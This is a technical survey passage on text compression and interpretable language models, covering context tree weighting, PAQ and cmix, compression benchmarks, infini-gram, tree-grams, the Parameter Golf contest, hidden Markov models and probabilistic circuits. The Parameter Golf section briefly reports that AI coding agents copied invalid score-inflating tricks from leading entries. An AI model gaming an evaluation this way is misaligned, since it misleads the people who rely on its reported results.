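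The guarantee for Bayesian mixtures takes a precise form here. Compare the method with any tree of K contexts whose probabilities someone has set perfectly for the text in hindsight. On a text of n symbols, with n at least K, the method's code is longer by less than

(2K − 1) + K × (½ log₂(n/K) + 1) + 2 bits.

The first term is the number of extra bits needed because the tree is unknown, the second is the number needed because its probabilities are unknown, and the last 2 bits come from arithmetic coding. The bound holds for every string of any length, whether or not a tree produced it. The file enwik9, the billion bytes of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used, has 8 billion bits. On this file, the method would use at most 78 million bits, or about 10 megabytes, more than a tree with ten million contexts.

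But the bound only guarantees that the method predicts nearly as well as the best context tree, and even that tree may predict English badly. Like the Sequence Memoizer, a context tree can use a distant word such as "cricket" only through a context that includes all the letters in between, and what it learns after "bank" does not carry over to "embankment".

Willems and colleagues mention a version of context tree weighting without a depth limit, which approaches the lowest possible loss for any stationary, ergodic source. The statistics of such a source do not change over time, and a single long sample reveals all of them. Even if English met these conditions, the theorem does not give the amount of text the method would need to get close to that loss.

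### From Bayesian averages to learned weights

Practical compressors gave up exact Bayesian averaging in stages. Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which Cleary and Witten introduced in 1984, counts which characters followed each context. If the next character has never followed the longest matching context, PPM falls back to a shorter one (He, 2026, *tufazip*). Designers usually set the probability of falling back by a rule of thumb, whereas context tree weighting derives its proportions from a prior. A person can still trace a PPM prediction to particular counts.

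Matt Mahoney's PAQ programs departed much further from Bayes. In PAQ, many models independently predict the next bit, and a small neural network combines their predictions. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) describes the standard technique, logistic mixing, which converts each model's probability p_i to its log odds, ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)), sums these with weights w_i, and converts the sum back to a probability.

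Suppose one model gives a 0.9 probability that the next bit is a one and another gives 0.6. A Bayesian average has to lie between the two. With both weights equal to 1, logistic mixing multiplies the odds, 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and gets 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If the models draw on different evidence, this extra confidence may be justified. When the bit arrives, the program adjusts each weight by

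η × (bit − p) × ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)),

where p is the combined probability and η is a small constant. This is gradient descent on log loss, the method that trains neural networks.

Unlike a Bayesian mixture, a learned mixture can beat its best component over a whole text, because one model's strengths can make up for another's errors. But its weights are not the probabilities that each model is right. They need not add up to one, and some can be negative. The learned mixture also lacks the guarantee that the prior gives a Bayesian mixture.

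When a model had only a few tables of counts and one set of weights, a person could still list what each table contributed to a prediction. PAQ's successors made this much harder. Byron Knoll's cmix, first released in 2014, added more models and more layers of mixing, so a single count affects the prediction through several sets of learned weights. Version 12, from November 2016, made cmix partly a black box by adding an LSTM, a recurrent neural network whose internal state has no stated meaning.

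The readable parts already accounted for most of the compression. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* reports that version 11 reduced enwik9 to 123.2 million bytes, or 0.985 bits per byte. Version 12 reduced it to 121.9 million, which is 1% smaller, and took about 50% longer.

### The Large Text Compression Benchmark in 2026

Mahoney's benchmark ranks programs by the size of the compressed enwik9 file plus the size of the zipped decompression program. A program that contained a lot of knowledge from other text would be large, so entries have to learn nearly everything from enwik9 as they compress it. The Bayesian and neural entries therefore learn from the same billion bytes, which is one of the hardest conditions to meet for a fair comparison.

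The scores of the leading entries measure how well they predict text, because these programs use their predicted probabilities to compress it with arithmetic coding. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs. If one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, the equivalence fails for compressors in general.

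The table combines entries from Mahoney's list of 25 March 2026 with tufazip, which Tommy He of Tufa Labs submitted in September. Sizes include the program.

| Program | Method | Million bytes | Bits per byte | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | Transformer | 105.4 | 0.843 | About a week, on two B200 GPUs |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107.3 | 0.858 | 67 hours, with a GPU |
| cmix v21 | Context mixing with an LSTM | 108.2 | 0.866 | 173 hours |
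| fx2-cmix | Context mixing with a neural mixer | 110.4 | 0.883 | 76 hours (to decompress) |
| jax-compress | LSTM | 113.4 | 0.907 | 31 hours, on a TPU |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.8 | 1.022 | 23 minutes |
| ppmd J1 | PPM | 184.0 | 1.472 | 15 minutes |
| CTW 0.1 | Context tree weighting | 212.0 | 1.696 | 5 hours |
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.581 | 2 minutes |

Tufazip ranked second when He submitted it on 7 September. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, none of which relied on a neural network alone. Every leading approach now includes neural networks, but they have not made the other predictors redundant.

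Context tree weighting needs twice as many bits as the best transformers. This is weak evidence against exact Bayesian averaging, since the CTW entry used only 144 megabytes of memory and a different implementation might do much better. Durilca'kingsize, a PPM program that Mahoney lists with results from 2009, used 13 gigabytes and needs 19% more bits than nncp, but it ran in 23 minutes on an ordinary processor. Every program ranked above Durilca'kingsize in the March list is either a neural network or a context-mixing program.

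The ranking also depends on the amount of text. cmix compresses the first 100 million bytes of the file to 14.6 million bytes and nncp compresses them to 14.9 million, not counting the size of the programs. On the full billion bytes, nncp is ahead. A transformer that starts with random parameters has to learn even the simplest regularities by small adjustments, while a table of counts can help predict a phrase the second time it appears. With more text, the transformer's ability to generalise makes up for its slow start.

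Some progress on the benchmark has little to do with better models of language. In 2021 cmix adopted ideas from two other programs, one of which reordered the Wikipedia articles to make them easier to compress. The total fell by 3.6%, more than three times the improvement that came with the LSTM.

### How size and time limits choose the winner

The Hutter Prize uses the same file but restricts computation. Entries must run without a GPU, in under 50 hours and with less than 10 gigabytes of memory (Fraser, 2026, *The Hutter Prize*). These limits exclude the top two programs on Mahoney's March list, because nncp ran on a GPU and cmix needed 31 gigabytes of memory.

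The Hutter Prize record in April 2026 belonged to fx2-cmix, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted in 2024 and which ranked third on the March list. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists it at 110.8 million bytes, slightly more than Mahoney does, because the two contests have different rules. The next winner has to get below 109.7 million bytes, an improvement of 1%. Variants of PAQ have held the prize since it began in 2006.

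Fx2-cmix used 99% of the permitted time and 95% of the permitted memory, so faster code is valuable even if it doesn't improve the predictions directly. *Cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission based on the same family of programs, sped up the code by 76% and used the saved time for a larger LSTM. It also included 23,002 bytes of pretrained neural network weights. If the time limit were half an hour instead of 50 hours, the best program on the March list would be durilca'kingsize, which makes its predictions from counts.

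Counting the program's size similarly influences the design of the transformers. Nncp has about 200 million parameters, but its file does not include them. The decompressor repeats the training instead, so it takes as long as the compressor.

Tufazip adds a small amount of advance training. Its starting network, which has two layers and 34 million parameters, was trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies those layers to build a network with twelve layers and 163 million parameters, which continues to learn from the file. To be worth including, the stored network has to shrink the compressed text by at least its own size.

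### Adding pretrained models to the comparison

Llama 2's raw rate of 0.71 bits per byte is better than any score in the table, even though Delétang and colleagues tested it on isolated chunks of 2,048 bytes. If its parameters counted toward the compressed size, it would come last by a wide margin. Delétang and colleagues concluded that the size of a dataset limits how large a model is worth using to compress it, because beyond that limit a larger model adds more bytes than its better predictions save.

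Another problem with testing such models on enwik9 is that the file is public, so a large model may have seen much of it in training. *Nacrith*, a compressor based on the 135-million-parameter language model SmolLM2, was tested on a British government report to avoid this problem. The report is 333,794 bytes long and was published in October 2025, a year after SmolLM2's release.

Nacrith compressed the report to 30,171 bytes, cmix to 47,897 and gzip to 91,348. Counting the models as well adds 270 million bytes to Nacrith's total, assuming two bytes for each of SmolLM2's parameters and ignoring the rest of Nacrith's code. For cmix and gzip, it adds the program sizes from Mahoney's list.

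| Compressor | Compressed report | Model or program | Total bytes | Bits per byte without model | Bits per byte with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nacrith | 30,171 | 270,000,000 | 270,030,171 | 0.723 | 6,472 |
| cmix v21 | 47,897 | 281,387 | 329,284 | 1.148 | 7.89 |
| gzip | 91,348 | 38,801 | 130,149 | 2.189 | 3.12 |

The order reverses, with gzip moving from last to first. Once the size of its program is counted, cmix saves almost nothing compared with storing the report uncompressed.

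The size of the model would matter less with a longer text. Nacrith compresses this report to 17,726 fewer bytes than cmix does, or 0.053 fewer per byte of text. At that rate, it would take about 5 billion bytes of similar text to offset Nacrith's 270 million bytes of parameters. The real figure would be higher, because cmix compresses better as it processes more text. It uses 1.148 bits per byte on the short report but only 0.864 on enwik9, before counting its program.

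Even the rates that don't count the model don't compare the two designs on equal terms. SmolLM2 was trained on a huge amount of other text beforehand, while cmix had to learn almost everything from the report. The gap between 0.723 and 1.148 therefore reflects the value of pretraining as well as any advantage of neural networks. Part of the gap also comes from what Nacrith's developers built around the network, including an n-gram model, a correction that adapts to each document, and more precise rounding of the probabilities. These additions make Nacrith's file 26% smaller than the 40,747 bytes that FineZip, another compressor based on the same SmolLM2 model, needed for the report.

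Pretrained models are also slow. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues criticise recent papers on compression with large language models for leaving out running times, and call the models' speed "painfully low".

Models other than neural networks can also be pretrained. A program could collect counts from other text in advance and use them to predict a new document, and a Bayesian model could treat those counts as earlier observations. The contests discourage this too, because a large table of counts adds to the total size just as a network's parameters do.

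## Counting word sequences in trillions of words

Outside the compression contests, a counting model can use as much text as a large language model does, and researchers have now built such models from trillions of words. Like plain n-gram tables, they are fully or partly glass-box but not Bayesian.

### Looking up the longest match

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the largest n-gram model at the time, using 5 trillion tokens from four public text collections. An ordinary table would have been impractical. They estimated that listing every 5-gram in just 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and that longer sequences would take far more.

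Infini-gram keeps the text itself and adds a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. In the text "the bank was closed and the bank was open", two entries start with "bank was": "bank was closed and…" and "bank was open". Sorting alphabetically puts them next to each other, so a program can count the phrase by finding the first and last entries that start with it. The same entries show that "closed" and "open" each follow the phrase once. The program finds the first and last entries by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 halvings for 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average and needs no GPU.

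To predict the next token, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the corpus and uses the frequencies of the tokens that followed it. It ignores shorter contexts, whereas the Pitman–Yor model blends them in. If the longest match occurs only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1 and every other token gets zero. A person can trace any prediction to the documents it came from.

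### Accuracy and the amount of text

Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on the Pile, a varied collection of English text, using 360 billion tokens from the same collection as its corpus. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus. The figure was above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long, but the median match was only 6 tokens.

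In more than half of all cases, only one token had ever followed the match. That token was correct 75% of the time. In the other 25%, which amount to at least an eighth of all tokens, infini-gram gave the correct token a probability of zero, which makes its log loss infinite. Smoothing would solve this problem, but Liu and colleagues did not use it, so they report no perplexity for infini-gram alone.

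In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) ran infini-gram with corpora of different sizes and measured how often its most probable token was correct on three test sets: the Pile, web pages from FineWeb, and BabyLM, a small collection modelled on the language children encounter.

| Model and corpus | Tokens | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
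| Infini-gram, BabyLM | 18.9 million | 39.0% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Infini-gram, OpenWebText | 10.3 billion | 20.1% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Infini-gram, Pile | 383 billion | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | about 2 trillion | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

Moving infini-gram from OpenWebText to the Pile gave it 37 times as much text and closed about a third of its gap to Llama 2 on FineWeb. If each doubling of the text kept adding the same number of percentage points, infini-gram would need roughly 270 trillion tokens to match Llama 2. This estimate is crude, partly because the Pile is also more varied than OpenWebText. The kind of text can matter more than the amount. On the BabyLM test, 18.9 million tokens of BabyLM text gave better predictions than 20,000 times as many tokens from the Pile.

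### Why exact matches run out

Suppose a text could continue in 20 equally likely ways at each step, which is a perplexity of 20. This is realistic, since a small version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of about 23 on the Pile. There would then be 20^k possible sequences of k tokens, and a corpus of N tokens should contain about N / 20^k copies of each.

| Length of sequence | Copies in 360 billion tokens | Copies in 5 trillion | Copies in 5 quadrillion |
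|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 112,500 | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion |
| 8 tokens | 14 | 195 | 195,000 |
| 10 tokens | 0.04 | 0.5 | 488 |
| 12 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.2 |

Each additional token of context requires 20 times as much text. In a corpus of N tokens, the expected number of copies of a context falls to one at a length of log N / log 20, which is 8.9 tokens for a corpus of 360 billion tokens and 9.8 for 5 trillion. A corpus a thousand times larger than infini-gram's would increase this length only to 12.1 tokens. This simplified calculation is close to the average match of 8.1 tokens that Liu and colleagues measured with 360 billion tokens. Match lengths vary more in real text than in the example, since quotations and standard legal phrases can match for dozens of tokens while an unusual sentence stops matching after three or four.

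A lower perplexity doesn't change the conclusion. The largest Llama 2 model has a perplexity of 4.65 on the Pile, which would still leave about 2 × 10^33 possible sequences of 50 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

### Adding the table to a neural network

Infini-gram is more useful in combination with a neural model. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

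P = λ × P_infini-gram + (1 − λ) × P_neural.

They chose λ on separate validation text, using one value when only one token had followed the match and another otherwise. The neural model keeps every probability above zero, so the combined loss is finite.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the neural model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2. If infini-gram gives it 1, the average is 0.6, which lowers the loss by 1.58 bits. If infini-gram gives it zero, the average is 0.1, which raises the loss by 1 bit. A match that is right three times out of four therefore helps considerably here, though it would help less if the neural model already gave the correct token a high probability.

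These are the perplexities on the Pile's test set. The GPT models split text into tokens differently from Llama 2, so the figures are comparable only within each family.

| Neural model | Alone | With a table of 360 billion tokens | With a table of 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.86 | 13.58 | – |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
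| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

With the larger table, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicts text about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter version also improves, by 0.15 bits per token with the smaller table and 0.24 with the larger one. Part of the benefit comes from text that was not in the neural model's training data. But GPT-J was trained on the Pile, and a table built from the Pile still improves its predictions by 0.15 bits per token, so the table must preserve details that the network failed to learn.

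At seven bytes per token, the larger table takes up 12.6 terabytes of storage, about 90 times as much as the parameters of the largest Llama 2. The combination also contains a black box, and its lower perplexity did not lead to better generated text. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that infini-gram sometimes predicted irrelevant tokens, which led the text off course.

### Finding matches in the present text

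A document often repeats its own names and phrases, which may be rare elsewhere. Transformers predict these repetitions with induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy the token that followed it. Kim and colleagues built a version of the induction head by hand and added it to infini-gram. They later named it the generalized induction head in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025).

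The model looks for exact matches in both the corpus and the present text. If either match is long enough, at roughly eight tokens or more, it uses the longer one. Otherwise it turns to approximate matches in the present text. A small transformer with three or four layers converts each stretch of text into a vector, and the model compares the current stretch with every earlier one. Its similarity score is

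exp(−(1 − c) / 0.1),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each earlier stretch then counts as a fraction of an exact match.

Suppose a story contains "the embankment was steep" and "the shop was closed", and now continues "the bank was". If the cosines are 0.95 and 0.80, the scores are 0.61 and 0.14. With no other candidates, "steep" gets a probability of 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.14), or about 82%. The method can therefore use evidence about embankments to predict a sentence about a bank, which the Pitman–Yor model could not do. But it can only use evidence from the current text, which was at most 1,024 tokens long in the tests.

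Even so, approximate matching without a corpus reached 42.7% accuracy on BabyLM, compared with 33.5% for infini-gram with 383 billion tokens of the Pile. Combining the methods raised this to 49.4%. On the Pile test, accuracy rose only from 49.2% to 50.3%, and on FineWeb it fell from 39.3% to 38.0%. The switching rule probably caused the fall, because it discards the corpus whenever the match is short, even when the corpus would predict better. Llama 2 remained 13 to 19 percentage points ahead on all three tests.

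Kim and colleagues' model is only partly interpretable, though they say it "maintains complete interpretability during inference". A person can see which earlier passages contributed to a prediction and how much each one counted. But the similarity scores come from a neural network that learned to imitate a large language model's judgements, and the network's vectors have no stated meanings.

Transformers resemble counting models in more than their ability to copy. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction head can match contexts approximately, with effects similar to those of the classical smoothing built into counting models.

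### Tree-grams and the value of longer contexts

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a learned formula. The model, called a tree-gram, predicts each token from the previous n − 1 tokens, with n up to 32. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a complete table for n = 32 would need about 10^125 entries. The largest tree-gram with this vocabulary has 139.5 million parameters.

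Each token starts as a vector of d numbers, which the model combines in layers. At some points in a layer, it multiplies two neighbouring vectors number by number, so that (2, 0.5) and (1, 4) give (2, 2). It then multiplies the result by a learned matrix. At other points, it applies a matrix to a single vector. A small neural network then processes the result. For n = 32 tokens, the successive layers have 32, 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2 vectors. The model then works back down through the last vector in each layer to produce probabilities for the next token. The designer chooses n, which limits how much preceding text the model can use, and d, which limits how much detail it can represent.

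Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT models. They compared the results with the n-gram entropy, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve from the previous n − 1 tokens alone. This entropy falls as n increases, since an ideal predictor can ignore extra context that doesn't help.

Counts can't measure this entropy for long contexts. Even in these simple stories, 60% of the distinct eight-token sequences occurred only once. Das and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of well-trained deep networks, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama and a different type of network called Mamba. These reached almost the same loss at each context length, which suggests they were close to the entropy. No model's expected loss can be lower than the entropy, so any error from the networks' imperfections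 makes the estimate too high.

Tree-grams matched the estimated entropy up to about n = 8. Infini-gram, smoothed with the frequencies of single tokens, improved only up to n = 4, then got worse and levelled off. At longer contexts, the deep networks had a lower loss than tree-grams. But the networks had trained on about six times as many tokens, so Das and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with transformers matched on parameter count, context length and training steps. Tree-grams did better than the shallow transformers up to about n = 8, but the deep ones did better at longer contexts. Increasing d kept reducing the tree-gram's loss, and better training methods might narrow the gap further.

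Tree-grams are only slightly more readable than an ordinary network. In the arrangement that Das and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each vector on the way down depends only on a known stretch of the context. A person can therefore tell which tokens could have affected the vector, but not what its 1,024 numbers represent. This arrangement's loss was 0.06 bits per token higher than that of one without such clear boundaries. Removing the small neural networks, while keeping the number of parameters the same, raised the loss by another 0.18 bits.

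The shape of the tree doesn't reveal English grammar either. When Das and colleagues let the model choose among 36,720 shapes, it concentrated on a few. But two training runs with different random starting points shared none of their 100 most probable shapes.

Das and colleagues present tree-grams as an experimental tool and don't claim that they outperform the best networks. Because n and d control the complexity of the text a tree-gram generates, researchers can use that text to study how transformers learn. In one experiment, small transformers were used to estimate the learning rate for a larger one. Training the small transformer on simplified TinyStories text gave a better estimate than training it on the real stories. The advantage disappeared on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

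### Parameter Golf

In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest with too little storage for the large indexes that infini-gram depends on. Each entry, including its code, had to fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At seven bytes per token, 16 megabytes would hold an infini-gram index of about 2.3 million tokens. Entries were scored by bits per byte on unseen FineWeb text. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries.

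leon2k2k2k recounts in *Parameter Golf* that the winning entry, a transformer, reduced the score from the baseline's 1.2244 to 1.0565. Many participants tried to lower their scores further by counting token sequences in the test text after the model had scored it. The table of counts starts empty, so it adds nothing to the size of the entry. Some of these entries scored below 1.0, far better than the rest.

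Those scores were invalid. Some programs checked the token they were supposed to predict before selecting whether to use the counts. Others produced probabilities that added up to more than one. The organisers banned these tables, called n-gram caches, on 27 March. Maio describes in *Return to the Competition* how the ban invalidated an entry that scored 0.9642. The problem spread partly because participants relied on AI coding agents, which OpenAI found sometimes copied invalid ideas from high-scoring entries.

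The most dramatic scores came from mixing a transformer with PPM-D, a version of the PPM compressor that predicts bytes. The transformer predicts whole tokens, so participants had to convert each token's probability into probabilities for its bytes. If a token had n bytes and probability p, they gave each byte p^(1/n). These still multiply to p, but the probabilities for the individual bytes are wrong.

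Suppose the next token must be one of four words, each with four letters and a different first letter, and both the transformer and PPM-D give each word a probability of 1/4. The correct probabilities for the letters of any one word are 1/4, 1, 1 and 1, because the first letter identifies the word. An equal mixture of the two models leaves these unchanged. The faulty method instead gives every letter a transformer probability of (1/4)^(1/4), or 0.707. Averaging this with PPM-D's correct values gives 0.479 for the first letter and 0.854 for each of the others, which multiply to 0.298. The loss falls from 2 bits to 1.75 without any improvement in either model's predictions, because the probabilities of the four words now add up to 1.19.

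With correct probabilities, PPM-D gave no improvement over the transformer alone. The winning entry did use one count-based predictor, which slightly raised the probability of tokens that had followed the same 16-token sequence earlier. OpenAI also highlighted an entry that gave the network learned features for pairs of adjacent tokens, thus using n-grams without keeping counts.

leon2k2k2k attributes the lack of larger gains to overlap, since the counts mostly identified tokens that the transformer already found easy. Infini-gram had more to add because its table covered hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. Where Llama 2 gave the correct token a very low probability, infini-gram still predicted it more than 20% of the time.

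## Hidden Markov models and probabilistic circuits

Counting models predict from exact words, so evidence about "bank" doesn't help them with "embankment". A model with latent variables can avoid this by assuming that each word comes from one of a limited number of hidden states. If both words often come from the same state, what usually follows one is evidence about what follows the other. In the models below, a computer can add up the probabilities of all possible hidden states exactly.

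### The forward algorithm

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text one word at a time. At each position it is in one of S states. The current state determines the probability of each word and the probability of moving to each state at the next position.

An example model has two states, named "noun" and "verb" after the words they favour. It starts in the noun state with probability 0.8. It moves from noun to verb with probability 0.6 and from verb to noun with probability 0.7. The sentence is "planes bank left", in which every word could be a noun or a verb ("planes" is a verb in "a carpenter planes wood").

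| Word | Probability in noun state | Probability in verb state | Running total, noun | Running total, verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planes | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| bank | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0102 |
| left | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.00087 | 0.00108 |

Each running total is the probability of producing the words so far and being in that state now. For "bank" as a verb, it is (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.0102. The last row adds up to 0.00195, which is the probability of the whole sentence, so the loss is about 9 bits. Listing all eight sequences of states and adding their probabilities gives the same total. The posterior probability that "left" is a verb also comes from the last row, and is 0.00108 / 0.00195, or 55%.

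This is the forward algorithm. A 20-word sentence has over a million possible sequences of two states, but the algorithm needs only four transitions per word. With S states it needs S² transitions per word, so doubling the number of states quadruples the work. At 32,768 states, that is about 1.07 billion.

### Fifteen bits of memory

Once we know an HMM's current state, the earlier words don't affect its predictions. Any information it uses from the past must therefore be carried by the state, and a choice among S states holds at most log₂ S bits. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that this limit applies to the mutual information between past and future, which is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in predicting the other. For 32,768 (2^15) states, the limit is 15 bits.

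A similar limit holds for any particular text. Discarding what the model had inferred from the earlier text and restarting it with all S states equally likely would add at most log₂ S bits to its total loss on the rest, for the same reason that a Bayesian mixture's loss is bounded. With 32,768 states, that is at most 15 bits, or 0.015 bits per word over the next thousand words.

The model can still predict well from recent words, because each new word updates the state, but the state has little room for facts that matter for a long time. If a story's hero has one of 1,024 equally likely names, storing the name takes 10 of the state's 15 bits. That leaves 5 bits, or 32 states, for the grammar and the subject. Storing two such names takes 20 bits, which requires more than a million states. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token in its context, so its memory grows with the text.

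Trained models may not even use all the memory they have. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained an HMM to imitate GPT-2 large and gave it the beginning "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" hardly changed its predictions, although "season" should have become much less likely. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured the effect on small images, using a related model with a tree of hidden states. With 2,048 states, the model could carry at most 11 bits between two parts of an image, but after training it carried an average of only 3.62. They estimated that the images had at least 8.37 bits of dependence to learn. Each doubling of the number of states raised the limit by one bit but the amount carried by only 0.23 bits.

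### Reaching tens of thousands of states

HMMs had fallen out of use as language models by the time Chiu and Rush (2020) built one with 32,768 states in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*. An earlier HMM in their comparison had 900 states.

They divided the vocabulary into 128 groups of words and gave each group 256 states of its own. Each word can come only from its group's states, so the forward algorithm considers 65,536 transitions per word instead of 1.07 billion. This restriction also reduces the model's useful memory. Identifying a state takes 15 bits, but the current word determines the group and therefore 7 of those bits, so at most 8 bits can carry information about earlier words.

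A small neural network computes the model's probabilities from a vector for each state and each word. In a version with 16,384 states, this reduced the parameters from 423 million to 7.2 million and the perplexity on validation text from 169 to 134. Chiu and Rush also switched off a random half of the states at each training step, to stop the model from relying on a few of them. Without this, the perplexity was 157.

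They tested the full model on two small collections, the Penn Treebank (929,000 words of training text) and WikiText-2 (2 million words from Wikipedia).

| Model | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using the last four words | 152.0 | 195.0 |
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| HMM, 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM, a leading model of the time | 57.3 | 65.8 |

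On the Penn Treebank, the HMM needed 0.28 fewer bits per word than Kneser–Ney, but 1.02 more than the AWD-LSTM and 0.39 more than the small LSTM, which used a comparable amount of computation per word. Adding states kept improving the HMM's predictions up to 65,536 states, the largest number tested, but each doubling helped less than the one before.

This HMM is only partly Bayesian. The forward algorithm applies Bayes' rule exactly to infer which state the model is in, but Chiu and Rush fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the single set of values that makes the training text most probable. A fully Bayesian HMM would also have a prior over the transition probabilities, like the one MacKay and Bauman Peto gave their word probabilities. Averaging over states and parameters together involves too large a sum to compute exactly, so this model would need an approximation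 such as sampling.

The model is also only partly a glass box. A person can list the words that each state makes most likely and check every step of a prediction, but nothing specifies what the states mean, and a neural network produced the probabilities.

### Probabilistic grammars

A probabilistic context-free grammar replaces the chain of states with a tree built from rules, each of which expands a symbol and has a probability. One rule might turn a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might turn a noun phrase into "planes". A tree's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities, and a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees that produce it.

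A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible trees with two branches at each split, even before we label them with symbols. The inside algorithm adds up their probabilities by working from short stretches of text to longer ones. For "planes bank left", it calculates the probability that each symbol produces "planes bank" and "bank left", then combines each pair with the remaining word. The work grows with the cube of the sentence's length. If the grammar allows every possible rule, it also grows with the cube of the number of symbols. Doubling the symbols then takes eight times as much work, while doubling the states of an HMM takes four times as much.

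In a grammar with S symbols, the words inside a phrase can affect the words outside it only through the phrase's symbol, so a phrase can share at most log₂ S bits of information with the words outside it. But a word can be inside several unfinished phrases at once, which gives the grammar more memory than an HMM with S states. In "the bank that the planes passed was steep", the grammar can keep track of the fact that "bank" is singular while it processes "the planes passed". An ordinary grammar generates each sentence independently, so it can't use one sentence to predict the next.

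Researchers commonly fit a grammar's rule probabilities by maximum likelihood, although some use Bayesian methods to search for whole grammars. In a 2019 paper, Kim, Dyer and Rush used neural networks to produce the rule probabilities. Chiu and Rush took the design of their network from that paper.

### Circuits of sums and products

The forward and inside algorithms consist entirely of additions and multiplications. A probabilistic circuit is a general model of this kind. It has three types of node:

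- An input node gives the probability of one variable's value, such as the word at position 2.
- A product node multiplies the values of the nodes below it.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of the nodes below it, with weights that add up to one.

In an HMM, the sum nodes average over the previous states and the product nodes bring in the probability of the current word.

In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that make marginal probabilities easy to compute. A marginal is the probability that some of the variables take particular values, whatever the values of the others. The nodes directly below a product node must have no variables in common (decomposability), and the nodes directly below a sum node must all cover the same variables (smoothness). To leave a word unspecified, a program sets that word's input nodes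 to 1 and evaluates the circuit once. This works because summing over the word's possible values affects only one factor in any product, and the probabilities at each input node sum to 1.

In the example, setting both probabilities for the second word to 1 gives "planes ___ left" a total probability of 0.01287. The probability that the missing word is "bank" is therefore 0.00195 / 0.01287, or 15%. GPT-2 has no such shortcut, so it would have to score the text with each of its 50,257 tokens to fill one gap exactly, and with about 2.5 billion combinations to fill two.

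A 2026 overview, *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes probabilistic circuits as a kind of hybrid between graphical models, which explicitly represent how variables depend on each other, and neural networks. Every node in a circuit represents a specific probability distribution, but in a large trained circuit, few of those distributions correspond to anything a person could name.

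### Making circuits larger

Adding states to a circuit helps only if training can use them effectively. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, trained HMMs with 128 to 1,250 states on WikiText-2. When training started from random values, adding states soon stopped improving perplexity.

Liu and colleagues solved this by using BERT, a neural network from Google, to assign the initial states. BERT converted the text from each position onwards into a vector. A program then sorted the vectors into as many clusters as the HMM had states, and the researchers treated each cluster as a state. This let them calculate the best transition and word probabilities for those states directly. They then dropped the assigned states and continued with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. With this method, performance kept improving as the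 models grew larger.

Some of this benefit may come simply from starting with states that differ. Shao and Liu prove that if all the states start identical, standard training methods keep them identical. In their tests on images, strong random noise was a better starting point than the neural suggestions at five of seven model sizes.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for models with many states by replacing the full transition table with a Monarch matrix, which splits each transition into two steps. If the states are arranged in a square grid, the model first changes the row, with probabilities that depend on the column, and then changes the column, with probabilities that depend on the new row. For 262,144 states, this reduces the work per token from 69 billion operations to 268 million.

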